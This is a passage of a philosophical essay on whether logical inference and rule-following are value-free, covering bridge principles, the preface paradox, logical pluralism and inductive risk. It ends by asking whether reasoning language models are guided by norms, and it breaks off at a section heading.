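# Can logical inference and rule-following be value-free, and what does the answer imply for AI reasoning?

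## What would it mean for reasoning to be value-free?

Reasoning is forming or revising beliefs on the basis of other beliefs, and logic is the study of what follows from what. Philosophers have long argued about how far either involves values. Immanuel Kant held that logic teaches how the understanding ought to proceed, and Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, classed it with ethics as a "normative science", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*. Others hold that logic describes how truths are related and is no more evaluative than geometry. On this view, values are involved, if at all, only when someone asks how to use that description.

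The dispute now also applies to language models, computer systems that generate text, because they solve problems in logic and mathematics that people used to treat as the mark of a careful mind. If reasoning well requires treating certain standards as binding, then a model that reasons well already has some grasp of standards, but if reasoning is value-free, its success at logic may not be evidence of that.

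Reasoning is "value-free", as the term is used here, if one can fully describe it and use it without judging what is good, what matters or what ought to be. The opposite term, "normatively laden", has several meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

### Implication and inference

The argument "If it rained, the street is wet; it rained; so the street is wet" has a form logicians call modus ponens: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. P and Q can be true or false in four combinations. In two of them, P is false, so the second premise is false. In the third, P is true and Q is false, so the first premise is false. In the fourth, both premises and the conclusion are true. So the conclusion is never false when both premises are true, and that is all it means for the premises to imply the conclusion. Implication is a relation between propositions (the things that are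 true or false), and it would hold even if nobody had ever thought about rain.

Inference is a change in a reasoner's beliefs, made at a particular time and for a reason. Suppose the forecast leads Maya to believe that it rained, and she also believes that if it rained, the street is wet. She looks out of the window and sees that the street is dry. Her premises still imply that the street is wet, but she would be foolish to conclude that it is. She should give up one of her premises, probably the one she took from the forecast, but modus ponens doesn't determine which. This distinction between implication and inference is the basis of the philosopher Gilbert Harman's well-known attack on the idea that logic governs belief. Logic and belief are different subjects, though how far apart they are is a separate question.

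### Kinds of claim and kinds of norm

A remark about someone who ignores the dry street can be descriptive, evaluative or prescriptive. "She concluded that the street was wet" is descriptive. "That was a bad inference" is evaluative because it grades what she did. "She ought to drop one of her premises" is prescriptive. Evaluations and prescriptions are both normative claims, and the usual test for whether they follow from descriptions is Hume's Law, which holds that premises entail a normative conclusion only if at least one premise is normative. Blake-Turner and Russell (2018), in *Logical pluralism without the normativity*, assume this principle throughout their case that logic is purely descriptive.

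MacFarlane (2017) discusses an example of Frege's in *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?*. "Every object is identical with itself" is a description, while "Don't judge, of anything, that it is not identical to itself" is a prescription. Deriving the prescription from the description requires a further premise, "Don't judge what isn't true", which is not part of logic.

It is also easy to mistake a goal for a norm. Many people aim to have a lot of money, perhaps rightly, but as Blake-Turner and Russell point out, "she has a lot of money" is still a plain description that can be checked against a bank statement. They think "that sentence is true" is a plain description too.

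The word "norm" covers both standards of correctness and requirements on what someone ought to do or believe. *Three ways in which logic might be normative* (Steinberger 2019) distinguishes three kinds of norm. Directives guide a person who is deciding what to do or believe, evaluations set a standard that sorts acts or states into correct and incorrect, and appraisals ground praise and blame. In Steinberger's example, you lend your bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and she dies in an accident on the way to work. By a simple utilitarian standard, on which the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness, lending the bicycle was wrong. But you had no way of foreseeing the accident, so the standard could not have guided you, and nobody should blame you. A standard of correctness therefore need not give usable advice, and someone can fall short of it without being at fault.

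Norms also differ in whether the activity they govern could exist without them. The philosopher John Searle called traffic laws regulative, because a driver who ignores them is still driving. The rules of chess are constitutive, because someone who persistently ignores them has stopped playing chess. On one influential view, logical norms are constitutive of thinking, so they apply to every possible thinker. This view still allows for mistakes in reasoning, just as a chess player who makes an illegal move is still playing if she takes it back when someone points it out.

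Epistemic norms concern belief and inquiry, while moral norms concern how to live and how to treat others. One candidate epistemic norm is to believe what is true, and another is to believe only what the evidence makes likely. These can conflict, since good evidence sometimes points to a falsehood. A swindler who uses excellent evidence to work out which pensioner is easiest to rob acts immorally but may have made no epistemic mistake.

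### Three senses of "normatively laden"

A proof checker is a program that reads a formal proof line by line and accepts or rejects each line by fixed rules. Its output can be correct or incorrect, so its work is normatively laden in the sense that it can be assessed against a norm. Even a thermometer meets this weak condition, because its readings can be right or wrong. An engineer can describe everything the proof checker does without using evaluative words, and the standard of correctness can come entirely from the people who want valid proofs.

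A careful logic student is in a different position. She crosses out a line because she sees that it doesn't follow. The norm seems to help produce her work, which is what it means for a norm to guide her. This guidance need not be conscious. Steinberger thinks that most of it is unconscious, and a student can be sensitive to a principle that she couldn't put into words. Being guided by a norm also differs from meeting it, because a student who is trying to get a step right can still get it wrong. Her teacher marks the step as invalid and may add that she couldn't have been expected to see why, because the class hasn't covered that rule yet.

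Doctors also have to decide how much evidence is enough to treat a patient. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. The decision depends on both the probability of disease and the weight of the possible benefits and harms. *How do physicians decide to treat* separates estimating the probability from the next step, which is asking whether it exceeds the threshold at which treating and not treating are equally good.

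Whether to treat a patient depends on a value judgement as well as on the probability of disease. Let p be that probability, B the good that treatment does to a sick patient and H the harm that it does to a healthy one. Treatment is worth giving when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H / (B + H). This threshold is 10 per cent if B is nine times H, for example, and 90 per cent if H is nine times B. Two doctors who agree that p is 50 per cent can therefore disagree about treatment without either having misread a scan, because they may assign different values to B and H, which measure how much the outcomes matter.

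Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists are in the doctor's position whenever they accept a hypothesis. We want more evidence before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of some poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Henschen defends the two standard replies to Rudner in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*. Richard Jeffrey held that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities, not to accept anything. Isaac Levi held that values bear on decisions about how to act, but not on what to believe. If Levi is right, the doctor's values bear on what she prescribes but not on her diagnosis.

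The doctor can make that value judgement while being careless about the evidence, so reasoning can depend on values without being guided by epistemic norms. The student can check a derivation without any view about whether its conclusion matters. *Logic isn't normative* (Russell 2020) makes a similar, earlier division. It distinguishes three ways a theory can be entangled with the normative and argues that logic is entangled only in the weakest way. Russell is concerned with theories, whereas the answer for reasoners may differ from one to the next, even when they do the same problem.

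### Three reasoners, one output

Given "if P then Q" and "P", a person and a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers) each return "Q", and a proof checker accepts "Q" as the next line.

By the standard of implication all three are correct. What else could differ?

First, the process of reasoning could be value-free. A checker applying modus ponens matches the form of the premises and would do the same whatever P and Q were about. Other transitions depend on content. A language model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may be relying on an association with those particular words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use this example to distinguish content-specific processing from the kind modus ponens requires, where the subject matter makes no difference. People's reasoning is not always independent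 of content either. They are more likely to endorse an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable.

Another possible difference is that the person may come to believe Q, or may find Q incredible and give up P, while the checker has no beliefs to revise. Whether a language model has beliefs is controversial. Some philosophers would add that a step counts as an inference only if the reasoner also takes the premises to support the conclusion.

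The three might also respond differently to the next problem. We could replace the second premise with "Q" and ask whether P follows. (It doesn't, because the street may be wet from someone washing a car.) We could tell each of them that its last answer was wrong when it was right. Or we could let P be "the patient has no allergy to penicillin" and see whether any of them asks how we know. We can't predict their responses from the single output "Q". Millière and Buckner make the general point, in terms that cognitive scientists use, that performance on a task is at best defeasible evidence of the competence behind it. A system can succeed because its training data contained the test questions, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

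The model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. In pretraining, developers run it over a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, and have it assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model continues text well but is poor at following instructions. Further training on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked makes it usable as an assistant. For a reasoning model, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model generates attempts at, say, a mathematics problem, each with a chain of thought (the intermediate text before the answer). A program checks the answers, and the algorithm adjusts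 the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

We can't infer what the finished system is like from this training recipe alone. Millière and Buckner call one version of this mistake the redescription fallacy, in which people conclude that a model only predicts tokens because pretraining rewards token prediction. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model is guided by a norm because its training applied one. A program that checks answers assesses the model by an external norm on every training problem, but whether the model comes to be guided by that norm, or by something else that earns the same marks, depends on what the training put into the weights.

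### From reliable inference to normative competence

Someone impressed by a reasoning model might argue that because it reliably returns what its premises imply, it follows rules of inference, and that norms therefore guide it. They might infer from this that it has epistemic care, a standing concern to get things right that shapes how it inquires, checks and corrects itself. From that concern they might infer normative competence, the ability to recognise which norms and reasons apply to a case and to act on them because they apply.

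With people we rarely need to take these steps one at a time. Anyone who can follow a proof grew up among others who corrected her, relied on her and sometimes lied to her. A model has a different history, so each step needs its own evidence. (On the more demanding accounts of inference, some of the later steps are already packed into the word. "Reliable inference" at the start of the argument has to mean only reliable output, or the argument assumes what it sets out to prove.)

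Reliable output does not guarantee rule-following. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each remark in a giant database of possible exchanges. A similar machine could store the answer to every modus ponens problem that anyone will ever set it. It would conform to the rule, in that its answers are the ones the rule requires, but it is hard to see how the rule explains them. (Language models are not literally like this, as Millière and Buckner note, since they produce text that is absent from their training data.)

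A person can follow a rule without accepting it as a norm for their own reasoning. Intuitionists, for example, do not accept the classical rule that "A" always follows from "not not A". An intuitionist taking an exam in classical logic can still apply the rule because it is a rule of that logic, while denying that anyone ought to reason that way.

A reasoner can also be guided by norms of inference without epistemic care. A competitive debater, for example, might never draw an invalid conclusion and might withdraw any step as soon as an opponent faults it, yet never have wondered whether her premises are true.

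Someone can care a great deal about the truth and still be very bad at dealing with other people. Suppose a widower says at his wife's funeral that at least nothing could have saved her. A guest who has carefully checked her case notes then tells him the odds that an earlier operation would have worked.

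## Do the laws of logic tell anyone how to think?

In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege made two claims that are in tension. He wrote that the laws of logic prescribe, universally, how one ought to think if one is to think at all. In the same passage he wrote that any law about what is the case, including those of geometry and physics, can be taken as a prescription to think in conformity with it. If so, the law of gravity also prescribes how to think. Logic would stand out only by its generality, since its laws apply to thought about anything, whereas the law of gravity applies only to thought about things with mass.

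In a later essay, "Thoughts", Frege distinguished moral and civil laws, which are prescriptions that people can break, from laws of nature, which are general features of what happens and are never broken. He thought the laws of logic were closer to laws of nature, and that rules for thinking and inferring follow from them. According to *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?*, those rules are derivative because each depends on a norm outside logic. MacFarlane calls a discipline normative "in the weak sense" if we can derive prescriptions from it by adding true normative claims. Even biology is normative in this sense, since adding "Take care with poisonous snakes" lets us derive "Take care with rattlesnakes". He thinks Frege's passages only entitle him to call logic normative in this weak sense.

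### Harman's gap

Gilbert Harman thinks that even the weak connection is hard to state. In his view, a theory of reasoning would advise people on which beliefs to form, keep and give up, and modus ponens offers no such advice. He thinks people find it obvious that logic governs thought because they confuse logic with the theory of reasoning, and that once they distinguish the two, someone still has to explain how logic bears on reasoning.

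Harman also doubts that logic has any special relevance to reasoning. Someone who believes that a ball is red but denies that it is coloured seems to make much the same mistake as someone who believes "A and B" but denies A. Yet the step from "red" to "coloured" depends on what the words mean, and no law of logic covers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests conceding this point and asking how implication in a broader sense constrains belief. Most of Harman's critics have not addressed this doubt and have instead tried to explain how logical implication bears on what people should believe.

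The obvious principle connecting logic to thinking is that you ought to believe whatever your beliefs imply. This principle fails, for four reasons that come mostly from Harman, though there is a decent case for it. Implication is useful to anyone who wants true beliefs, because whatever true premises imply is also true, and if premises imply a falsehood, at least one of them is false.

One problem is that the principle required Maya to believe the dry street was wet, when she should have dropped a premise. The philosopher John Broome used a simpler argument to derive a worse result. Every proposition implies itself, so the principle implies that everyone ought to believe whatever they already believe, even if their only evidence is a horoscope.

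Believing everything that follows from our beliefs would also clutter our minds. "I am wearing blue socks" implies "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly", and we can go on adding alternatives forever. Forming these beliefs would waste mental effort.

Other implications are worth knowing but out of reach. The usual axioms of arithmetic might imply some surprising theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people ought to do only what they can do, it's false that everyone who accepts the axioms ought to believe the theorem. The same objection applies to the principle that people ought to avoid inconsistent beliefs, since an inconsistency can be just as hard to find.

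The last objection is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. Suppose a historian writes a book of 100 claims, each of which she has checked and believes. She also knows that careful historians make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of the claims is surely wrong. Her beliefs are inconsistent, because the 100 claims and the remark in the preface can't all be true. Yet she has no evidence against any particular claim, and withdrawing the preface would be vain. She believes each claim but disbelieves their conjunction (the claim that all 100 are true), and both attitudes seem reasonable. Unlike the theorem with the enormous proof, this case doesn't depend on the limits of human reasoning. The conjunction follows trivially from the claims, so endless time for logic wouldn't help her.

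### Narrow and wide bridge principles

A better principle might survive all this. John MacFarlane proposed in a 2004 conference paper that philosophers should search for one systematically, and he called what they were looking for a "bridge principle". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a bridge principle has the form:

If A₁, …, Aₙ imply C, then N(α(A₁), …, α(Aₙ), β(C)).

The first half of the principle is a fact about implication. In the second half, α is an attitude to the premises, such as belief, β is an attitude to the conclusion, and N is a normative claim about how the attitudes should fit together. Two of the three things MacFarlane varied are the type of requirement and its polarity. The principle can say that a person ought to have the attitudes, that she may have them, or that she has a reason to have them, which other reasons can outweigh. Its polarity is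 positive if it concerns believing the conclusion and negative if it concerns not disbelieving it. The negative requirement is easier to meet, because a person who suspends judgement or has never thought about the matter also meets it.

Third, the principles differ in scope, which is how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. With narrow scope, if you believe the premises, then you ought to believe the conclusion. With wide scope, you ought to make it the case that if you believe the premises, you believe the conclusion. The rule that you ought not to drink and drive has wide scope, since you can keep it by staying sober or by taking the bus. A wide-scope principle about belief likewise rules out a combination of attitudes and leaves open which of them to change. MacFarlane also allowed a third scope, with an "ought" on both halves, so that if you ought to believe the premises, you ought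 to believe the conclusion. Three types, two polarities and three scopes make 18 principles.

The principle that failed above is the narrow, positive one with "ought". Compare it with the wide, negative one:

If A₁, …, Aₙ imply C, then S ought not to believe all of A₁, …, Aₙ while disbelieving C.

Maya can comply with this by giving up the forecast. The principle doesn't tell her to do that rather than give up the claim that rain wets streets, but her other evidence may. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, thinks this is as it should be, since nobody should have expected logic alone to settle what to believe. Broome's objection also loses its sting. That a proposition implies itself now yields only that nobody should believe and disbelieve the same thing. Clutter is no problem either, because the principle never requires anyone to acquire a belief. (Negative polarity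 is what does the work here. The wide, positive version would still make the owner of the blue socks choose between believing the remark about pigs and giving up her belief about her socks.)

The theorem with the enormous proof is still a problem for the wide principle. A mathematician who accepts the axioms but disbelieves the theorem, perhaps because it looks absurd, breaks the principle and has no way of finding out. We could restrict the principle to implications that a person recognises. MacFarlane objected that the less logic someone knew, the freer she would then be to believe what she liked. He thought this was backwards, since people study logic partly to learn how they should have been reasoning all along.

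The historian openly breaks the wide principle too. If we weakened "ought" to "has a reason", her reason to admit that she is fallible could outweigh her reason to keep her beliefs in line with logic. But then someone could believe two simple premises, disbelieve their obvious consequence, and claim that he had stronger reasons for disbelieving it. MacFarlane thought that there is something wrong with such a person whatever his reasons. He ended up favouring two wide-scope principles, the strict negative one and a positive one on which people have a reason to believe what their beliefs imply. The positive one counts against a man who believes A and believes B but has no opinion on "A and B". MacFarlane accepted that the historian ought to be consistent and ought to admit her fallibility, and that she can't do both.

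This conclusion is unsatisfying because, although obligations do sometimes conflict, there doesn't seem to be any independent sign that the historian has done something wrong.

### Degrees of belief

A common response to the preface paradox is that the historian isn't equally sure of everything. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a bridge principle for credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 (certain that it's false) and 1 (certain that it's true). If A₁, …, Aₙ imply C, then a person's credences ought to satisfy:

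cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

The formula is easier to understand in terms of doubt. Let the uncertainty of a proposition be 1 minus its credence. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is no greater than the probability that some premise is false, which in turn is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. The uncertainty of the conclusion therefore can't exceed the total uncertainty of the premises:

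1 − cr(C) ≤ (1 − cr(A₁)) + … + (1 − cr(Aₙ)).

Rearranging this gives Field's inequality.

If a valid argument has two premises, each with a credence of 0.99, the lower bound on credence in the conclusion is 0.99 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.98, so anyone that sure of the premises has to be nearly as sure of the conclusion. With 100 such premises, the doubts of 0.01 each add up to 1. The bound is then 99 − 99 = 0, and the inequality no longer restricts credence in the conclusion.

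The historian can therefore have a credence of 0.99 in each of her 100 claims and a very low credence in their conjunction without breaking the principle. How low it should be depends on how her mistakes are related. If they are independent, her credence in the conjunction should be 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so she should think it more likely than not that the book contains an error. If she somehow knew that exactly one claim was wrong and had no idea which, she would have a credence of 0.99 in each and 0 in the conjunction, the lowest value the principle allows. For a pamphlet with three claims, the lowest value allowed is 0.97, so an author who professed a credence of 0.99 in each claim while doubting that all three were true would be making a mistake.

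This explains both why the historian seems reasonable and why the pamphleteer doesn't, while MacFarlane's strict principle explains only the second.

The bound has its own problems. It applies even when the conclusion is hard to prove from the premises. If n is 0, meaning that the conclusion follows from no premises, the bound requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those nobody will ever prove. Some philosophers also suspect that logic adds nothing of its own here, since the inequality is a theorem of probability theory, although the usual axioms of probability do mention logical truth. Harman also denied that people have numerical credences they can reason with.

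### Guidance, evaluation and blame

Whether these drawbacks matter depends on what we want a bridge principle for. Steinberger, who separated directives, evaluations and appraisals, argues that the people in this debate have been answering different questions. Harman wanted advice "of a sort a person can take", which is a directive. Field, in his later work, wanted an evaluation. MacFarlane seems to have wavered between evaluations and appraisals. So Harman could be right that we can't get usable advice from logic, even if Field is right that logic sets a standard.

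The objections from clutter and the enormous proof count against a directive, because a directive has to be advice that people can follow. They don't count against an evaluation, just as the difficulty of predicting a bicycle accident doesn't count against a utilitarian standard of right action. MacFarlane's complaint that ignorant people get off lightly counts against an evaluation that depends on what a person happens to recognise, but not against a directive, which has to start from what she can recognise. Appraisals lie in between, since we expect more of a logician than of a beginner.

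The preface paradox also looks different when we judge the historian's beliefs by whether they are true. If the book contains an error, she has a false belief about canals, and if it doesn't, her remark in the preface is false. Her inconsistency guarantees only that at least one of her beliefs is false, and nobody need blame her for that.

She still needs advice about what to believe, and Field's inequality is poor advice because few people know their credences precisely enough to add them up. Steinberger proposes instead that when an implication holds in a person's best estimation, she has a reason of varying strength to keep her beliefs in line with it. This reason is practically an "ought" in ordinary cases with a handful of premises, but humility can outweigh it when there are a great many, as in the preface case.

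Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, replies that the number of premises isn't what matters. Suppose someone believes that 1 is less than 2, that 2 is less than 3, and so on up to 10,000, and then learns that "less than" is transitive. She has thousands of premises for the conclusion that 1 is less than 10,000, and humility doesn't justify doubting it. Evershed's other example has only two premises. If you know that you are reading, and know that a brain in a vat wouldn't be, then you know that you aren't a brain in a vat. But you don't know that you aren't one. It follows that you don't know you are reading, which is hard to accept. Evershed thinks this is a small version of the preface paradox, in which good epistemic norms support each of three beliefs that can't all be true.

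Field's inequality handles the numbers well. Someone who is certain of every link has no doubt to add up, so the bound stays at 1 however long the chain. The inequality is stricter about the brain in the vat. A reader with a credence of 0.9 in each premise must have at least 0.8 in the conclusion that she doesn't know she is reading, so she can't also be confident that she does know. If that is right, her three beliefs are an unsolved puzzle, and she has to become less sure of at least one of them, while the historian doesn't have to change anything. The two cases differ in the amount of doubt in the premises, and a rough directive to be wary of long arguments with uncertain steps could use that difference without any arithmetic.

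Evershed instead bases principles on invalidity. Reasoning well involves both believing what follows and not treating something as following when it doesn't. In the evaluative version, a person ought not to come to believe a conclusion by deduction from premises that don't imply it. The directive applies when, in her best estimation, the premises don't imply the conclusion, and the appraisal applies when she ought to recognise that they don't.

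Suppose Maya sees a wet street and concludes that it rained. If she takes this to be a deduction from "If it rained, the street is wet", she has made a mistake. If she treats rain as the most likely explanation, Evershed's principle doesn't apply, because it restricts how she forms the belief, not whether she may hold it. This is why the principle avoids most of Harman's objections. It doesn't require anyone to believe every trivial consequence of their beliefs, and a historian can still say in her preface that her book contains errors. However, "deduction" has to include failed attempts at deduction, or the principle would forbid something impossible.

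The principle also requires very little. A person who never drew a conclusion from anything would comply with it perfectly. The directive gives even less guidance, because people seldom try to deduce a conclusion they can see doesn't follow. Evershed has a plausible norm of reasoning that mentions logic, which meets Harman's demand for one, but it doesn't restore the old idea that logic teaches people how to think.

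### Does the norm come from logic?

Gillian Russell's objection applies even to a bridge principle with no counterexamples. As Massolo (2023) presents it in *The normative role of logic for reasoning*, the argument starts from the claim that logic studies the things that are true or false and the relation of necessary truth-preservation between them. We can define that relation without normative vocabulary, so the laws of logic are descriptive. Given Hume's Law, we need a further premise to get from "A implies B" to a claim about what someone ought to believe. An example is "If something is true, there is reason to believe it", which belongs to a theory of belief.

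Russell allows that logic is weakly entangled with the normative, but this doesn't require logic itself to be normative. MacFarlane's separate classification helps show what a stronger entanglement might be. Besides a weak sense in which a discipline can be normative, which biology also satisfies, he describes a strong sense and a conceptual sense. In the strong sense, some of the discipline's basic principles are normative or reduce to normative claims. In the conceptual sense, we can't understand some of its basic concepts except through their relation to normative ones.

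Field's view would make logic normative in at least the conceptual sense. For him, to regard an argument as valid is in large part to accept a constraint against fully believing its premises without fully believing its conclusion. If he is right, Hume's Law doesn't prevent logic from being normative, because a claim of validity is not purely descriptive. The disagreement with Russell matters for whether reasoning can be value-free, because on Field's view anyone who really regards an argument as valid has accepted a norm, whereas on Russell's she may have accepted only a fact.

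*Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* gives a reason to doubt Field. Some logicians count the step from "It is raining" to "It must be raining" as valid, but allow a person to be confident of the first and have no confidence at all in the second, which violates Field's inequality. If the inequality were part of what "valid" means, these logicians would not be talking about validity. Yet they seem to be, even if they are wrong, because they offer arguments about it that other logicians have to answer.

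MacFarlane leaves open another way for logic to be normative, through the concept of truth. Suppose that valid arguments are those that preserve truth, and that people ought to believe only what is true. This norm might belong to the concept of belief, just as "Assert only what you know" might help define assertion without telling us what knowledge is. In that case, logic has no special connection to norms. But if "true" partly means "what judgement aims at", then validity is partly normative because truth is. Blake-Turner and Russell reject this when they treat "that sentence is true" as a plain description. This disagreement is about truth rather than logic, so a better bridge principle won't settle it.

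Massolo accepts that bridge principles can't by themselves explain why a logical fact imposes an obligation, but answers Russell by treating reasoning as a social institution in which people exchange reasons to justify or refute a conclusion. Searle argued that facts about institutions can entail obligations. If Ann has promised to pay Ben five pounds, she has an obligation to pay him, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. Massolo holds that logical rules likewise constitute the practice of exchanging reasons, that logical facts are institutional facts, and that anyone who joins the practice takes on its obligations. Bridge principles then state the obligations that participants already have.

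This account fits argument between people rather well. If Ben asserts two premises and Ann points out what they imply, he has to accept the conclusion, take back a premise or show that she is mistaken. The account fits implication less well. "The street is wet" is true whenever the two premises are, and this doesn't seem to depend on any institution. It would hold even if nobody had ever argued about anything. Russell could therefore accept everything Massolo says about the practice and reply that its rules rely on logical facts without being those facts. She could also ask whether the rules bind someone who reasons alone or declines to take part.

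### What is left if Russell is right

Bridge principles can still be true. Evershed makes this point in a footnote, and it follows from Russell's position, since descriptive facts and norms of belief together yield many prescriptions. But the added norm determines what the prescription is, as well as giving it force.

Suppose people ought to believe a proposition only if it is true. Consistency is then a strict requirement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because anyone with inconsistent beliefs has at least one false belief. Suppose instead that people may believe whatever their evidence makes likely. The historian's evidence makes each of her 100 claims likely, but it also makes it likely that at least one is wrong, so she complies with this norm even though her beliefs are inconsistent. Both results follow by the same logic, so people who disagree about the historian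 can agree about every law of logic and disagree only about which norm applies to belief.

The addition can be a desire instead of a norm. A defendant inventing an alibi has to work out what her story implies, because if she was at the cinema at nine, she can't also have taken a call on her landline at nine. She may be extremely good at this. Wanting the jury to believe her is enough to give her a use for logic, whether or not she thinks anyone ought to believe the truth.

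## Does choosing a logic or weighing evidence require value judgements?

Logicians disagree about which steps are valid, so a careful reasoner may have to choose between logics, though most people take theirs for granted, as the defendant with the invented alibi did. A careful reasoner also has to decide how much evidence is enough, because evidence rarely implies the conclusion drawn from it. If either choice depends on a judgement about what is good or what matters, the reasoning depends on values in the same way as the doctor's decision to treat a patient.

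### Choosing between logics

Suppose a mathematician proves that a contradiction would follow if no number had a certain property. In classical logic, the system most textbooks teach, she may conclude that some number has the property. Intuitionists object because they think a proof of existence has to provide such a number or a way of finding one, and hers provides neither. If A is "some number has the property", she has proved "not not A", and intuitionistic logic has no general rule for inferring A from that.

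The philosophers JC Beall and Greg Restall think that classical and intuitionistic logic are both correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they say that a conclusion follows from premises when it is true in every case in which all the premises are true, and they allow more than one reading of "case". If a case is a model that makes every sentence either true or false, "not not A" is true only when A is, and the result is classical logic. If a case is a stage in an investigation, the result is intuitionistic logic. At a given stage, "not A" is true only if A isn't true then or at any later stage. Suppose somebody first establishes A on Tuesday. "Not A" isn't true on Monday or Tuesday, so "not not A" is already true on Monday, when A isn't.

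On this view, the two sides mean different things by "follows" and needn't disagree about any fact, so choosing between them seems like choosing between chess and draughts. The encyclopedia's objection is that people also want true beliefs, and that Beall and Restall require every acceptable logic to preserve truth. If "not not A" is true, then so is A, and someone who uses only intuitionistic logic may miss it. Anyone who wants more true beliefs therefore has a reason to prefer classical logic. Intuitionists who aren't pluralists would reply that the step from "not not A" to A doesn't always preserve truth. But that is a disagreement about truth, and it isn't obvious why settling it would require a value judgement.

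Blake-Turner and Russell think that a logical theory is right if it accurately describes how language works. In Strong Kleene logic, a sentence can be true, false or neither, and the negation of a sentence that is neither is also neither. If Bob's height is borderline and we treat "Bob is tall" as neither, then "Bob isn't tall" is also neither, and so is "Bob is tall or Bob isn't tall". Classical logic makes that last sentence true whatever Bob's height. Whether sentences can be neither true nor false is a hard question, but it isn't about what anyone ought to do.

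Hartry Field, who proposed the bridge principle for credences, doubts that there is always a fact about which norms of reasoning are correct. He thinks we evaluate them by how well they promote our epistemic goals. These goals often compete, so there may be no single best logic. In the liar paradox, for example, "This sentence is false" seems to be true if it is false, and false if it is true. One response is to weaken classical logic, which makes many ordinary proofs harder or impossible. Another is to keep classical logic and restrict the principle that a sentence is true exactly when what it says is the case, which makes it difficult to say things like "everything she told you is true". Two logicians could agree about these drawbacks and still disagree about which are worse.

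Such a ranking is a value judgement, but it doesn't require any view about justice or human welfare. It involves weighing strength against simplicity and ease of expression, and someone could want all of these purely in order to find things out. Blake-Turner and Russell base their preferred version of pluralism on epistemic goals and still deny that logic is normative. This seems consistent, because "this logic serves that goal better" is a descriptive claim. Adopting the goal, or ranking it against another, is the value judgement.

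### Plumwood's criticism of classical negation

The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood thought that choosing a logic involves political values too. In "The Politics of Reason" (1993), she argued that Western thought relies on dualisms such as man and woman or reason and nature, in which people define the second term only as whatever the first is not, leaving it no character of its own. Plumwood found the same structure in classical negation, where "not A" covers everything outside A. Classical logic also allows any conclusion to follow from A together with "not A", which she took to be an extreme way of holding the two apart. She didn't want feminists to abandon logic. She preferred the treatment of negation in relevant logics, which she had helped to develop and which require premises to bear on their conclusions.

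One reply is that classical negation is symmetrical. If B is "not A", then A is equivalent to "not B", so neither sentence is primary. Intuitionistic negation lacks this symmetry, since A can be stronger than "not not A". Negation also applies to sentences, and "Anna is not a man" leaves open everything else about Anna. The view that women are merely "not men" is a false belief about women, which we can reject without changing our logic.

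This reply doesn't address the claim that classical negation encourages people to think in dualisms. If classical negation did have that effect, it would be a political reason to teach a different logic. But we would need evidence about students to establish the effect, and it wouldn't show that any classically valid argument has true premises and a false conclusion. Some arguments for relevant logic don't depend on Plumwood's politics, such as the oddity of deducing that the moon is cheese from a contradiction about the weather.

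### How much evidence is enough?

Most reasoning isn't deductive. A chemist who tests a sample from a batch of medicine can't deduce that the rest of the batch is safe. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of science itself, requires value judgements. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so we need stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even asked themselves the question. He set aside the familiar points that scientists choose their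 problems for personal reasons and have human prejudices, since his opponents could reply that those values come in before the science starts, or that a better scientist would keep them out.

The doctor's threshold works for any hypothesis if we can put numbers on the mistakes. Acting on a hypothesis when it is false is a false positive, with cost C₁ (for the doctor, the harm to a healthy patient). Failing to act on it when it is true is a false negative, with cost C₂ (the benefit that an untreated patient misses). If p is the probability that the hypothesis is true, acting is better when

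p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch is fit to sell. For the belt buckles, selling a faulty batch might cost 1, for some refunds, and scrapping a good one might cost 9. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For the drug, the costs might be 9 for poisoning customers and 1 for destroying a good batch, giving a threshold of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the probability is 0.6 in both cases, the manufacturer should sell the buckles and destroy the drug. (Poisoning customers is obviously much worse than nine times the loss of a batch. At 9,999 times, the threshold is 0.9999.)

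In the formula, the evidence determines p and values determine the costs. So an obvious reply to Rudner is that scientists should supply p and leave the costs to other people.

### Reporting probabilities

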